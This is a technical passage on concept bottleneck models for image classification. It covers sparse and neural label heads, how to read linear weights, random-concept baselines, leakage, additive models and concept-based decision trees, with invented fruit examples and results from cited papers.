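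Across six image datasets with between 7 and 102 classes, AnyBottle selected 145 concepts on average and scored 0.4 points lower than its teacher. On three of the datasets, the first 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the full list's accuracy. The skin lesion dataset was again the exception, requiring 135.

There is less evidence for stopping early, which the paper's main text illustrates with only three images. Confidence is also an imperfect sign that an image is easy. A model that is wrong but confident also stops early, so its mistake comes with a short explanation. Stammer and colleagues add that the selected concepts will reproduce any misleading shortcut the teacher relies on, but they expect a short list of concepts to make the shortcut easier to notice.

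The gate of Schrodi and colleagues and early stopping in AnyBottle shorten explanations of single predictions, but the reader loses the short, fixed list of concepts for each class. With an ordinary sparse head, if "goldfinch" has five nonzero weights, only those five concepts can affect its score, and a person can check this before the model processes any image. With the gate, the list is still fixed in principle, because each concept contributes nothing up to its offset and contributes linearly after that. But many more concepts could matter, and the list becomes short only for a given image. Early stopping gives up more, because whether the tenth concept counts depends on the model's confidence after the first nine. The same concept with the same score can therefore affect one prediction and not another.

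### Reliance on one concept

A head with five concepts per class may in practice depend on one or two. Srivastava and colleagues show a photograph of a bobolink that VLG-CBM classified correctly. "Black v on the back" contributed 4.30 to the score and "black and white striped head" 1.94, while everything else together added less than 0.4. A photograph taken from the front could hide the bird's back and remove most of this evidence.

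When two concepts carry nearly the same information, the L1 penalty favors giving most of the weight to the slightly better one. Schrodi and colleagues found that their head relied too much on a single concept, so they added dropout. They removed each concept at random 20% of the time during training, which forced the head to spread its weights. Moderate dropout sometimes improved accuracy too, but on ImageNet higher rates made the model use more concepts per image, which works against the gate's purpose of limiting that number.

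Errors are easier to trace when the predictor relies on few concepts. In one skin-lesion image, the Mechanistic CBM wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

### Accuracy that collapses at small budgets

Some models lose most of their accuracy when the budget is small. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) tested a label-free model that used a version of CLIP trained on 20 million captioned images. Its best accuracy on ImageNet was 55.3%, but it scored 7.7% with five concepts.

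Their own model represents each concept as a cone in a curved space, where general concepts have wide cones and specific ones have narrow cones. A concept is active only if the image falls inside its cone, so most scores are zero before the head does anything. To check whether this sparsity alone explained their better results, they also ran the label-free model with only the highest concept scores kept for each image. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in percent:

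| Concept budget | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free model | 39.7 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| Label-free model, highest scores only | 25.0 | 39.1 | 55.1 | 61.3 | 63.1 |
| Hyperbolic model | 44.3 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 69.7 | 71.8 |

Keeping only the highest scores made the label-free model much worse at budgets of five and ten, but made little difference at 20 or more. The highest-scoring concepts often don't separate the classes. "Animal" may score highly for both a fox and a wolf, while "bushy red tail" scores lower but distinguishes them. Discarding low scores from a finished model is therefore a poor way to shorten its explanations.

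The hyperbolic model does better at every limit on the number of concepts, but its accuracy still drops sharply when the limit is low. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from a best of 58.1% to 17.9% with five concepts.

How far accuracy falls depends heavily on the network that supplies the concept scores. The label-free method that reached 7.7% accuracy here reached 60.3% on ImageNet in tests by Srivastava and colleagues, also with five concepts per class, using a network already trained to classify ImageNet. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the concept labels. When De Santis, Tong and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-weight model, the Mechanistic CBM's ImageNet accuracy with about five concepts per prediction fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. Averaged over budgets of 5 to 30 concepts, accuracy fell by only 5 points.

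Plotting accuracy over the whole regularisation path is more informative than reporting it at one budget. A steep drop at the sparse end suggests that the individual concept scores are too weak or too general to separate the classes. Good concepts should produce a flat curve, but VLG-CBM's curve was just as flat with meaningless phrases like "bird pizza" as concepts. Before trusting a flat curve, a designer should repeat the whole procedure with meaningless concept names, as De Santis, Tong and colleagues did, and check that accuracy falls at small budgets. In their own model, real concepts gave higher accuracy than meaningless ones at three to five concepts per prediction, but about the same accuracy from about ten upwards.

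## Reading the weights of a linear predictor

A sparse head with five weights per class is short enough to read but easy to misinterpret. A weight gives the change in a class's score when one concept score rises by one unit and the others stay the same. It can be a badly wrong measure of how important the concept is, or of whether the concept is evidence for the class, though people tend to read it in these ways.

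### Scale

A weight means little without the spread of the scores it multiplies. Suppose a head fitted to raw scores has these weights for "banana" (the numbers in all the fruit examples are invented):

| Concept | Weight | Standard deviation of the score | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "brown spots" | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A typical change in "yellow" moves the banana score by 3, while a typical change in "brown spots" moves it by only 0.8. The weight on "brown spots" is four times as large, but its score typically varies by only 0.2. The weights can be made comparable by standardising the concept scores before fitting, as the usual procedure for sparse heads does, or by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its concept's score afterwards.

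For a single image, a concept's contribution is its weight times its standardised score. If "yellow" has a weight of 3.0 and a banana's "yellow" score is 1.5 standard deviations above average, "yellow" contributes 3.0 × 1.5 = 4.5.

A list of the top five concepts should also give the sum of the remaining contributions, because the list can leave out decisive concepts. Srivastava and colleagues compared several models' explanations of the same bird photograph. In LM4CV, a model with a dense head, the largest contribution was 101 and the concepts outside the top five added up to −171.5. In LaBo, the top five concepts contributed 0.02 each and the rest added up to 41.

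### Differences between classes

A softmax output layer computes e^score for each class and divides by the total. Adding the same amount t to every score multiplies every term by e^t, which cancels. So a designer can add the same number to a concept's weight for every class without changing any prediction. These three sets of weights for "yellow" are equivalent:

| | Banana | Lemon | Cherry | Sum of absolute values |
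|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4 | 5 | −3 | 12 |
| After subtracting 2 | 2 | 3 | −5 | 10 |
| After subtracting 4 | 0 | 1 | −7 | 8 |

Only the differences between the classes' weights have a fixed meaning. In every row, banana's weight is 1 lower than lemon's, so each extra unit of yellowness multiplies the odds of banana against lemon by e^−1, or about 0.37. Someone who sees only banana's weight of 4 in the first row would think yellowness always favours bananas.

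The L1 penalty makes this worse because it favours the row with the smallest sum of absolute values. Here that row gives banana a weight of zero, which suggests that yellowness plays no part in recognising bananas, even though it separates them from cherries. More generally, the penalty favours a weight of zero for the class with the median weight, so a zero in a sparse head with hundreds of classes often means "the same as for most other classes".

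With a softmax head, a reader can see why the model chose banana over lemon by subtracting the lemon weights from the banana weights. A head with a separate sigmoid for each label doesn't need this subtraction, because it computes each label's probability independently.

### Correlated concepts

A concept can have a large weight even if it has nothing to do with the label. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed this for models that decode brain recordings. Let one measurement be signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and another be the noise alone, x₂ = d. Then x₁ − x₂ = s, so the weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, and x₂ has as large a weight as x₁.

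The same can happen with photographs. Let s be 1 for a banana and −1 for a cherry, and suppose that warm light (d) makes any fruit look yellower:

| Fruit | "Warm light" (d) | "Yellow" (s + d) | "Yellow" − "warm light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Banana | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cherry | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Cherry | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A cherry in warm light gets a higher "yellow" score than a banana in cool light. Subtracting the "warm light" score corrects for this, which is why its weight is −1. Warm light is equally common for both fruits in this data, so the negative weight does not mean that bananas are rarer in warm light.

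Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists lighting and weather among the likely suppressors in image classification. A suppressor's weight can also be positive. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best weights are (1, 2), although the second measurement contains no information about the class by itself. The 2 is partly due to the measurements' different scales, but multiplying each weight by its measurement's standard deviation gives about 1.8 and 0.8, and 0.8 is still far from zero.

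This matters more when the concepts are strongly correlated. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the best weights for one informative feature and one suppressor with normally distributed noise. The suppressor's weight is −c·s₁/s₂ times the other weight, where c is the correlation between the two noise terms and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.2, the suppressor's weight is only a fifth of the other in magnitude.

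Haufe and colleagues test whether a concept is related to the decision by calculating the covariance between the concept's score and the head's output. In the fruit table, the covariance is 1 for "yellow" and 0 for "warm light". For a softmax head, the difference between two classes' scores serves as the output.

Making the weights sparse does not remove the need to convert them to covariances. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors, some of which picked up a signal and some a distractor, and compared each model's weights with the true locations of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 with no penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. All three models put large weights on a patch of sensors that received no signal. Converting the weights to covariances raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99.

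Wilming and colleagues conclude that linear weights are misleading explanations, because they define an important feature as one that is statistically related to the label. They show that two common alternatives, removing a feature and shuffling its values, also assign importance to suppressors. But their definition concerns the data. The weight of −1 on "warm light" correctly describes the head, which subtracts that score. The weights show how f works, but a person who wants to know which concepts are evidence for a banana needs the covariances.

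Interventions on a suppressor need particular care. For the cherry in warm light, setting "warm light" to 0 changes the output from −1 to 1, so the model now predicts a banana. This does not show what the model would predict in neutral light, because the "yellow" score still includes the effect of the warm light.

### Absent concepts

Explanations often give the absence of a concept as a reason, and whether they do so can depend on where the designer puts zero. The banana head from the first section has weights of 4 for "yellow" and −4 for "round" and a constant of −2. For a banana with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, there are two ways to split up the same score. The second measures each concept from its average over the training images, here 0.5 for "yellow" and 0.6 for "round":

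| | Measured from zero | Measured from the average |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| "round" | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When concept scores are measured from zero, "yellow" is the main reason for predicting a banana and "round" counts slightly against it, but when they are measured from the average, the main reason is "NOT round". Standardised scores are always measured from the average, so they produce many explanations like "NOT round".

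Srivastava and colleagues counted how often absent concepts were among the top five contributions for each of 5,790 bird photographs. Absent concepts made up 23% of these contributions in a label-free model and 0.6% in their own VLG-CBM. For one photograph, four of the label-free model's top five contributions were absences, such as "NOT a brown and white color scheme". An absence can be a good reason for a prediction when it rules out a similar class, as "not round" separates a banana from a lemon. But a bird lacks most of the features on a long list, so readers learn little about its appearance from a list of absences.

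A "NOT" in an explanation can also be false. Suppose the average logit for "yellow" is 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an image has a logit of 2. Its standardised score is −2, so the explanation lists "NOT yellow", although the model assigns "yellow" a probability of 88%. Explanations should show the probability next to the contribution so that the label doesn't mislead readers.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues use "NOT" for a negative weight in their diagrams of whole classes, but for a negative score in their explanations of single images. If the concept "yellow" has a negative weight and a positive score, it therefore appears as "NOT yellow" in the diagram and as "yellow", with a negative contribution, in the explanation.

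### Why random concepts can work

These remedies help only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after, and high accuracy is poor evidence that they do. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) replaced bird attributes written by the language model GPT-3 with one to five random English words. With 512 concepts, the random words gave the same accuracy on CUB as the GPT-3 attributes.

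Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this result. Let z be the d features that a frozen network computes for an image. Each of the k concepts is a random weighted sum of these features, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the concept scores are W_c z for a random matrix W_c. Take any linear classifier on the features, with score wᵀz + b. The best linear head on the random concepts approximates that score with an expected squared error of

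E(k) ≤ λmax(1 − k/d)‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d.

Here λmax is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. With 512 features, using 256 random concepts halves the bound, and using 512 reproduces the classifier exactly.

An example with two features, z₁ and z₂, shows how this is possible. Let the random concepts be A = z₁ + z₂ and B = z₁ − 2z₂. Neither concept has any meaning, but (2A + B)/3 = z₁ and (A − B)/3 = z₂. A linear head can therefore recover both features and form any linear combination of them.

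The proof extends this to fewer concepts than features:

1. A head with weights v on the concepts has the same effect as weights W_cᵀv on the features. These combined weights must lie in the k-dimensional subspace that the concepts span.
2. The head can match the part of w that lies inside the subspace, so only the part outside causes an error.
3. The subspace has a random orientation, so on average it contains a share k/d of the squared length of w. The part outside has an expected squared length of (1 − k/d)‖w‖².
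4. An error in the weights with squared length L causes an expected squared error of at most λmax·L in the output.

Real networks may need even fewer random concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that if the features occupy only an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts are enough for an exact reconstruction. On CIFAR-100, they found that models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

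Sparsity weakens the effect because recovering the features usually takes a combination of many random concepts. A head with five concepts per class can use only five random directions for each class. Even the best five out of 512 typically capture less than a tenth of the squared length of w. But the theorem is about squared error, and a classifier can have a large squared error and still rank the right class first. Srivastava and colleagues measured the accuracy of heads on random concepts, in percent:

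| Dataset | Frozen network | 5 concepts per class | Average over 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CLIP | 25.4 | 40.1 |
| CUB | Trained on CUB | 68.9 | 73.4 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0 | 39.6 |
| ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet | 41.5 | 62.0 |

Random concepts benefit from a network that has already learned the classes, so limiting each class to five concepts is a much weaker safeguard with such a network, and most of the protection is gone at a limit of 30.

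### When two linear layers collapse into one

In many recent models, the concept predictor is itself a linear layer on top of frozen features z. If "yellow" is 2z₁ + z₂ and "round" is z₁ − z₂, then a banana score of 3 × "yellow" − "round" equals 5z₁ + 4z₂. A single layer with weights of 5 and 4 gives the same score without any concepts. In general, W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z, where W_c contains the concept predictor's weights and W_f contains the label predictor's weights.

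In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained concept predictors on features from a standard image network, ResNet-50, to match the similarity scores that a vision-language model called SAIL gives to an image and a phrase. One set of phrases came from GPT-3, and another consisted of 2,500 random strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw". They trained each model ten times. On ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the choice of phrases made almost no difference to linear models, which scored over 85% even with random strings or terms from Roman law.

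Their remedy is to give the concept predictor two layers with a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative values with zero. With this change, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The ReLU also lowered accuracy with real concepts, so they trained the head to imitate a linear classifier fitted directly to the features, a technique called distillation. These are the accuracies on ImageNet100 with real concepts, in percent:

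| Concept predictor | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| With a ReLU | 82.3 | 85.6 |

The classifier they imitated scored 91.3%.

The ReLU makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, which is useful for testing, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores mean what their names suggest. Tapli and colleagues overstate its effect when they say it forces predictions to depend on the concepts. With random strings, the model's accuracy drops by 25 points but is still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The concept predictor's second layer and the head are also both linear, so they still collapse into a single layer on the units behind the ReLU.

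A weight table can still be correct despite the collapse. If a weighted sum of features does track yellowness, the weight on "yellow" fairly describes how the model uses it. Having few concepts or a sparse head also restricts what the collapsed matrix can be. Accuracy can't confirm that the concept names are right, so a designer has to check the concept scores separately.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared learned heads with a fixed head that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes. They knew this rule because they used synthetic images of single objects in 36 classes, each defined by a shape, a colour and a texture. Heads learned from the predicted concepts reached at least 99% accuracy in every model. With the fixed head on the same concept scores, accuracy fell to 54% for a label-free model with CLIP labels and to 4% for VLG-CBM, close to the 3% expected from guessing. The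 learned heads had used other information in the scores. VLG-CBM's object detector was trained on natural photographs and handled plain geometric shapes poorly, so its result would probably be less extreme on ordinary images.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a check before training. It uses entropy to measure whether a few concepts stand out for each image, and lower is better. With SAIL on ImageNet100, real concepts scored 3.66 and Roman law terms 4.50. With CLIP the two scores were almost equal, and on CUB the Roman law terms scored slightly better than the real bird attributes. The check is therefore unreliable with CLIP, which many concept bottleneck models use.

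### A checklist for a weight table

1. Run the test with meaningless concept names from the previous section. If accuracy barely changes at the same number of concepts per class, don't use the weights to explain which concepts matter.
2. Fit one linear head to the continuous concept scores and another to the thresholded ones. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses the difference in accuracy to measure how much information thresholding removes. If the gap is large, the weights may reflect more than whether each concept is present.
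3. If the correct rule for some classes is known, apply it to the predicted concepts. A learned head that does much better than the rule is probably compensating for bad concept scores.
4. Find out whether the weights apply to raw or standardised scores, and multiply weights on raw scores by the standard deviation.
5. For a softmax head, choose a rival class and subtract its weights before reading anything, including the zeros.
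6. Calculate the covariance of each concept with the difference between the two class scores. If a concept has a large weight but a covariance near zero, it is probably correcting another concept.
7. When explaining one image, show each concept's probability beside its contribution, and include the sum of all the contributions left off the list.

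## Using a neural network as the label predictor

A linear head has one weight for each concept and class, which a person can at least look up, but a neural head has no equivalent. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of all the concept scores and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and the output layer combines the hidden units. A concept such as "yellow" therefore acts through every hidden unit, and its effect depends on the other concepts. Researchers disagree about whether a concept bottleneck model with such a head is still interpretable.

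### The case for and against

Koh and colleagues used a neural network as the label predictor in their knee x-ray model and still described the model as interpretable. The x-ray can affect the grade only through the ten concepts, and changing a concept's value gives explanations such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would not have predicted severe arthritis". These explanations are exactly true of the model, because the label predictor itself recomputes the grade from the changed concepts. A network that predicts concepts alongside the label can't give such explanations, since changing a concept there doesn't change the label.

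Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if its output can be traced to the values of meaningful concepts, provided the model has learned those concepts properly. This definition does not depend on the form of the label predictor f, and they used a neural network for f on four of their five datasets.

Debot and colleagues call neural label predictors black boxes because nobody can know in advance how they will treat an input. In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) also class a neural network as a black box, even when its inputs are named attributes of birds.

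An intervention on one input reveals less about other inputs when the label predictor is a neural network than when it is linear. In a linear head, raising "yellow" by one unit changes the banana score by the same amount for every image. In a network, the change depends on the other concepts. If both switches of the staircase lamp are down, flipping either one lights the lamp. Someone who tried each switch separately might conclude that the lamp is on whenever a switch is up, but it is off when both are up.

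A neural network written out as a formula is too long to read. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis and colleagues counted about 7.6 million terms and operators in a neural label predictor for CUB, or about 38,000 per species. Automated solvers can sometimes prove a single property of a small network, for example that it never outputs "apple" when "blue" is true. But someone has to think of the property first, whereas reading a short list of weights or rules can also reveal a dependence nobody thought to check.

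A neural head can be locally readable, but it isn't globally readable. Even the local reading assumes that each concept score encodes only its concept. When that assumption is false, a neural head can make the reading more misleading than a linear head can.

### How a network uses leakage

Suppose the concept predictor gives bananas a score of 0.75 for "yellow", yellow peppers 0.60 and lemons 0.90. A person reads "yellow: present" for all three. The label is "banana" or "not banana", and the head has two hidden units:

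output = 0.1 − ReLU(s − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − s),

where s is the score for "yellow" and a positive output means "banana".

| Fruit | Score for "yellow" | Output | Output after setting "yellow" to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pepper | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Banana | 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Lemon | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The network gets all three right using a difference that the explanation doesn't show. Because of this, the model stops recognising the banana if a person intervenes by confirming that it is yellow and setting the score to 1 (last column).

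A yes/no output that is linear in s cannot do this. Since 0.75 is halfway between 0.60 and 0.90, the output for the banana is the average of the other two outputs. If neither of those is positive, their average can't be positive either.

Linear heads are only partly protected, though, because they can still use any leak that runs in one direction, such as bananas scoring higher than everything else. With a softmax and a separate class for each fruit, a linear head can also pick out the middle band, in the same way that it can add digits. But for a single score, a linear softmax can give each class only one unbroken range, while a network can give a class several separate ranges.

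Thresholding the scores removes the bands. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label. The models still reached high accuracy with soft concepts, but fell to about 50% with hard concepts, as expected from guessing.

Hard (thresholded) concepts can still carry extra information on real photographs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* used the crowdworkers' original marks for each photograph instead of the majority vote for each species. A linear classifier identified the species 57% of the time from a jointly trained model's soft concepts and 52% from its hard concepts. The best classifier trained on the crowdworkers' marks reached only 37.5%, which the paper gives as a rough guide because a single worker marked each photograph. One likely reason for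 the gap is that a concept predictor can identify the species and then predict the concepts typical of it.

### Leakage and the choice of head

Parisini and colleagues measure task leakage with a score. For each concept it is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the predicted score, c the true value and H(y) the total uncertainty about the label. They average this over all the concepts. A second score measures inter-concept leakage in the same way. Both scores were close to zero for models with hard concepts. Across eight datasets, the first had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy that leakage cost a model when true values replaced all its concepts.

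The researchers also compared two models with neural heads on 3dshapes, a set of synthetic images of coloured solids. Both models predicted the concepts and the label with 100% accuracy. They differed only in the weight given to the concept loss in joint training, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers replaced all six concepts with their true values, the first model's label accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to about 33%. Thresholding already gave the right answer for every concept, so the second head must have depended on the exact scores, as in the banana example. Concept and label accuracy before the replacement did not reveal this dependence.

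However, if a linear head is too simple for the task, joint training can push the interactions it can't represent into the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues usually found more leakage in that case, and training harder on the concepts generally did not make up for it. They conclude that the extra leakage partly cancels the gain in readability from a linear head. Their experiment doesn't show that a neural head would have leaked less, because they kept the head linear and changed the task.

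The safest way to use a neural network as the label predictor is to train it separately on true concept values and then give it hard concepts as input. It then has no bands of soft concept values to exploit, and interventions give it the kind of input it learned from. However, people still can't read the network as a whole, and it is less accurate when the concept list is incomplete.

### Whether there is a bottleneck at all

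*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective. The concept loss encourages each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not penalise additional information. In the worst case, the internal value for one concept could encode the entire image while keeping the concept loss low.

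They argue that interventions have no sound basis for the same reason. To set "yellow" to true, a person needs to know which internal value corresponds to "yellow". If that value also depends on the lighting or the species, the concept alone doesn't determine it. The usual workaround is to use the 95th percentile of the logits.

Their remedy, the Minimal CBM, adds a penalty that pulls each score towards 3 when a yes/no concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes narrow bands harder to use. To test it, they withheld some attributes from the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about them the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts could. MPI3D contains images of simple objects on a robot arm, and the label is the object's shape. All figures are percentages:

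| Model | Withheld information, MPI3D | Label accuracy, MPI3D | Withheld information, CUB | Label accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the concepts contain little information about the shape, so nearly all of the standard model's accuracy comes from leakage, which the strong penalty removes. The results on photographs are much weaker. On CUB, the standard model kept no more withheld information than a network trained without concepts, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the strong penalty reduced the withheld information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of this information is difficult on varied images.

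### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can occur without making a model less interpretable, and calls leakage benign if both the extra information covers whatever the concepts leave out about the label and the information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. To encourage benign leakage, training adds a second label loss, computed after replacing every concept with its true value.

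The main test uses only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A model trained independently on them reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model, whose linear head also received 500 unnamed values from the image, reached 73.3% with the added loss. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model and gained more from interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' heads. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

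The overlap is weak evidence about readability. The five largest weights leave out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed values, which presumably account for most of the extra 26 points of accuracy. The comparison also requires weights, so it can't show that a neural head uses the concepts in the same way.

Another experiment in the paper seems to count against using interventions as a test of readability. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no concept loss, but replaced 22 of its units with true concept values during part of training. The trained network also responded well to interventions. If an opaque network can respond well to interventions, a good response doesn't show that a person understands the label predictor.

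Espinosa Zarlenga responds that calling a model "less interpretable" is untestable until someone defines the term. Global readability is one possible definition, and a model that relies on 500 unnamed values does not meet it, even if it responds well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that leakage may make interventions much less effective when new images differ from the training data.

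### Heads on concept embeddings

Models that use concept embeddings allow leakage by design. The training loss requires only that the vectors can predict the concept, so they can also carry information about the label. Parisini and colleagues report that removing up to 90% of the concepts on CUB leaves the accuracy of these models essentially unchanged.

The audit of CUB measured how far the displayed concept scores account for the predictions. It fitted linear classifiers to the scores and to the embeddings and compared them with the model's own accuracy, in percent:

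| Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From the concept scores | From the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
| One set per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 |

The embeddings recover almost all of the model's accuracy but the concept scores don't, so the information missing from the scores is in the embeddings, which a person can't read. When the audit also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. Someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

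Interventions on these models often work well, but this may partly be another effect of leakage. An intervention selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the concept's true value. Parisini and colleagues found that on CUB and a small artificial dataset, the matching vector contained more information about the label than the other vector did. Selecting it therefore gives the head extra information about the label as well as the concept's value. They call this alignment leakage, and did not find it on their other three datasets.

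A linear head on concept embeddings is still hard to read, because its weights apply to unnamed vector entries. Embeddings are a reasonable choice when people mainly want accuracy and the ability to correct the model, but the displayed concepts don't fully explain the model's predictions.

### One curve per concept

A neural additive model keeps some of a network's flexibility and remains possible to read. It gives each concept its own small network with one input and one output, and adds up the results. With several classes, Radenovic and colleagues compute the score for class l as

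b_l + Σᵢ w_il fᵢ(cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the score for concept i, fᵢ is its curve, w_il is the weight of that curve for class l and b_l is a constant. Plotting fᵢ against cᵢ shows exactly what the model does with that concept, whatever the other concepts are. All the classes share the curve, and each class's weight stretches, shrinks or flips it.

An additive head can still use leakage. The function that picked out bananas has only one input, so it could be the curve for "yellow". But the plot would peak at 0.75, and a person could ask why a very yellow fruit counts as less like a banana. For a yes/no concept, a curve that rises and then falls is a warning sign of leakage. A steadily rising curve doesn't rule out leakage, because bananas might score higher than other yellow fruit.

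With hard (binary) concepts, an additive head can represent only the functions that a linear head can. Any advantage it has over a linear head must therefore come from differences between soft scores, whether those differences reflect actual uncertainty or leakage.

Radenovic and colleagues also developed neural basis models, which build every curve from about 100 shared functions instead of training a separate network for each. They compared the heads on 278 soft concepts, using CUB and iNaturalist Birds, which has 1,486 species. The figures are accuracies in percent:

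| Head | CUB | iNaturalist Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5 | 39.3 |
| Neural additive | 76.3 | 41.9 |
| Neural basis | 76.8 | 42.3 |
| Neural basis with pairs | 77.7 | 46.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 | 45.8 |

On CUB, a label predictor that adds up one curve per concept matched the full network. On the larger dataset, it closed less than half of the gap between the linear head and the network, and closing the rest required interactions between concepts.

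A sum of curves cannot express an interaction, so it fails on the staircase lamp for the same reason as a linear head. Adding a function for each pair of concepts solves this, and a person can view each function as a heat map. But 278 concepts form 38,503 pairs. When predicting forest type from map data, a model with pairs reached 89% accuracy, compared with 97% for a neural network. Adding triples raised accuracy to 96%, but Radenovic and colleagues consider triples too hard to visualise to be interpretable.

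The curves also vary between training runs. In 100 runs on house prices, the average standard deviation of the curves was 0.99 for the neural additive model and 0.20 for the basis model. The curves disagreed most where there was little data. If most concept scores lie near 0 or 1, the middle of a curve will be the least reliable part, so a designer should retrain several times before treating a peak there as leakage.

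Even without pairs, the CUB head has 278 curves and 55,600 class weights to read. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) reduces the number of curves by learning which inputs to keep. On two datasets with 4,296 and 5,000 inputs, keeping 500 gave the best accuracy of the additive models tested, but 500 curves are far more than a person can remember.

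## Growing a decision tree over concepts

A decision tree can represent interactions between concepts without the hidden units of a neural network. Each internal node tests one concept, and the result determines which node comes next. The path ends at a leaf, which gives the label. The usual algorithm for building a tree, CART (classification and regression trees), starts with all the training examples in one group and repeatedly splits groups in two.

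### Choosing a split

CART looks for splits that leave groups with as few different labels as possible. One way to measure this is entropy, the uncertainty about the label of an example drawn at random from a group. If a share p_k of the group has label k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

A group with a single label has an entropy of 0, and an even mix of two labels has an entropy of 1. Schwartz and colleagues explain that entropy is also an upper bound on the share of the group that doesn't have the majority label.

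Suppose the training set contains eight photographs (invented, like the other fruit examples):

| Fruit | Photographs | "Round" | "Yellow" | "Soft" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 4 | no | yes | yes for two |
| Lemon | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Cherry | 2 | yes | no | yes |

Half are bananas and a quarter are each of the others, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. For each concept, CART computes the entropy of the two groups that a split would produce and averages them, weighted by size:

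| Split on | Entropy if present | Entropy if absent | Weighted average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "round" | 1 (2 lemons, 2 cherries) | 0 (4 bananas) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "yellow" | 0.92 (4 bananas, 2 lemons) | 0 (2 cherries) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| "soft" | 1 (2 bananas, 2 cherries) | 1 (2 bananas, 2 lemons) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The reduction is called the information gain. "Round" has the largest gain, so it becomes the first test. The bananas need no further tests. Among the other four photographs, "yellow" and "soft" each separate lemons from cherries perfectly. If CART breaks the tie in favour of "yellow", the finished tree labels round yellow fruit as lemons, other round fruit as cherries and everything else as bananas.

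### Pruning

A tree that keeps splitting will eventually fit noise in the training data. Cost-complexity pruning cuts it back to the subtree with the lowest value of

training error + γ × number of leaves.

Schwartz and colleagues used γ = 0.01 on a set of standard benchmarks, which means an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the training examples. That would be far too strict for CUB, where each species makes up about 0.5% of the photographs. With any γ above 0.005, a single leaf would score better than a perfect tree with one leaf per species.

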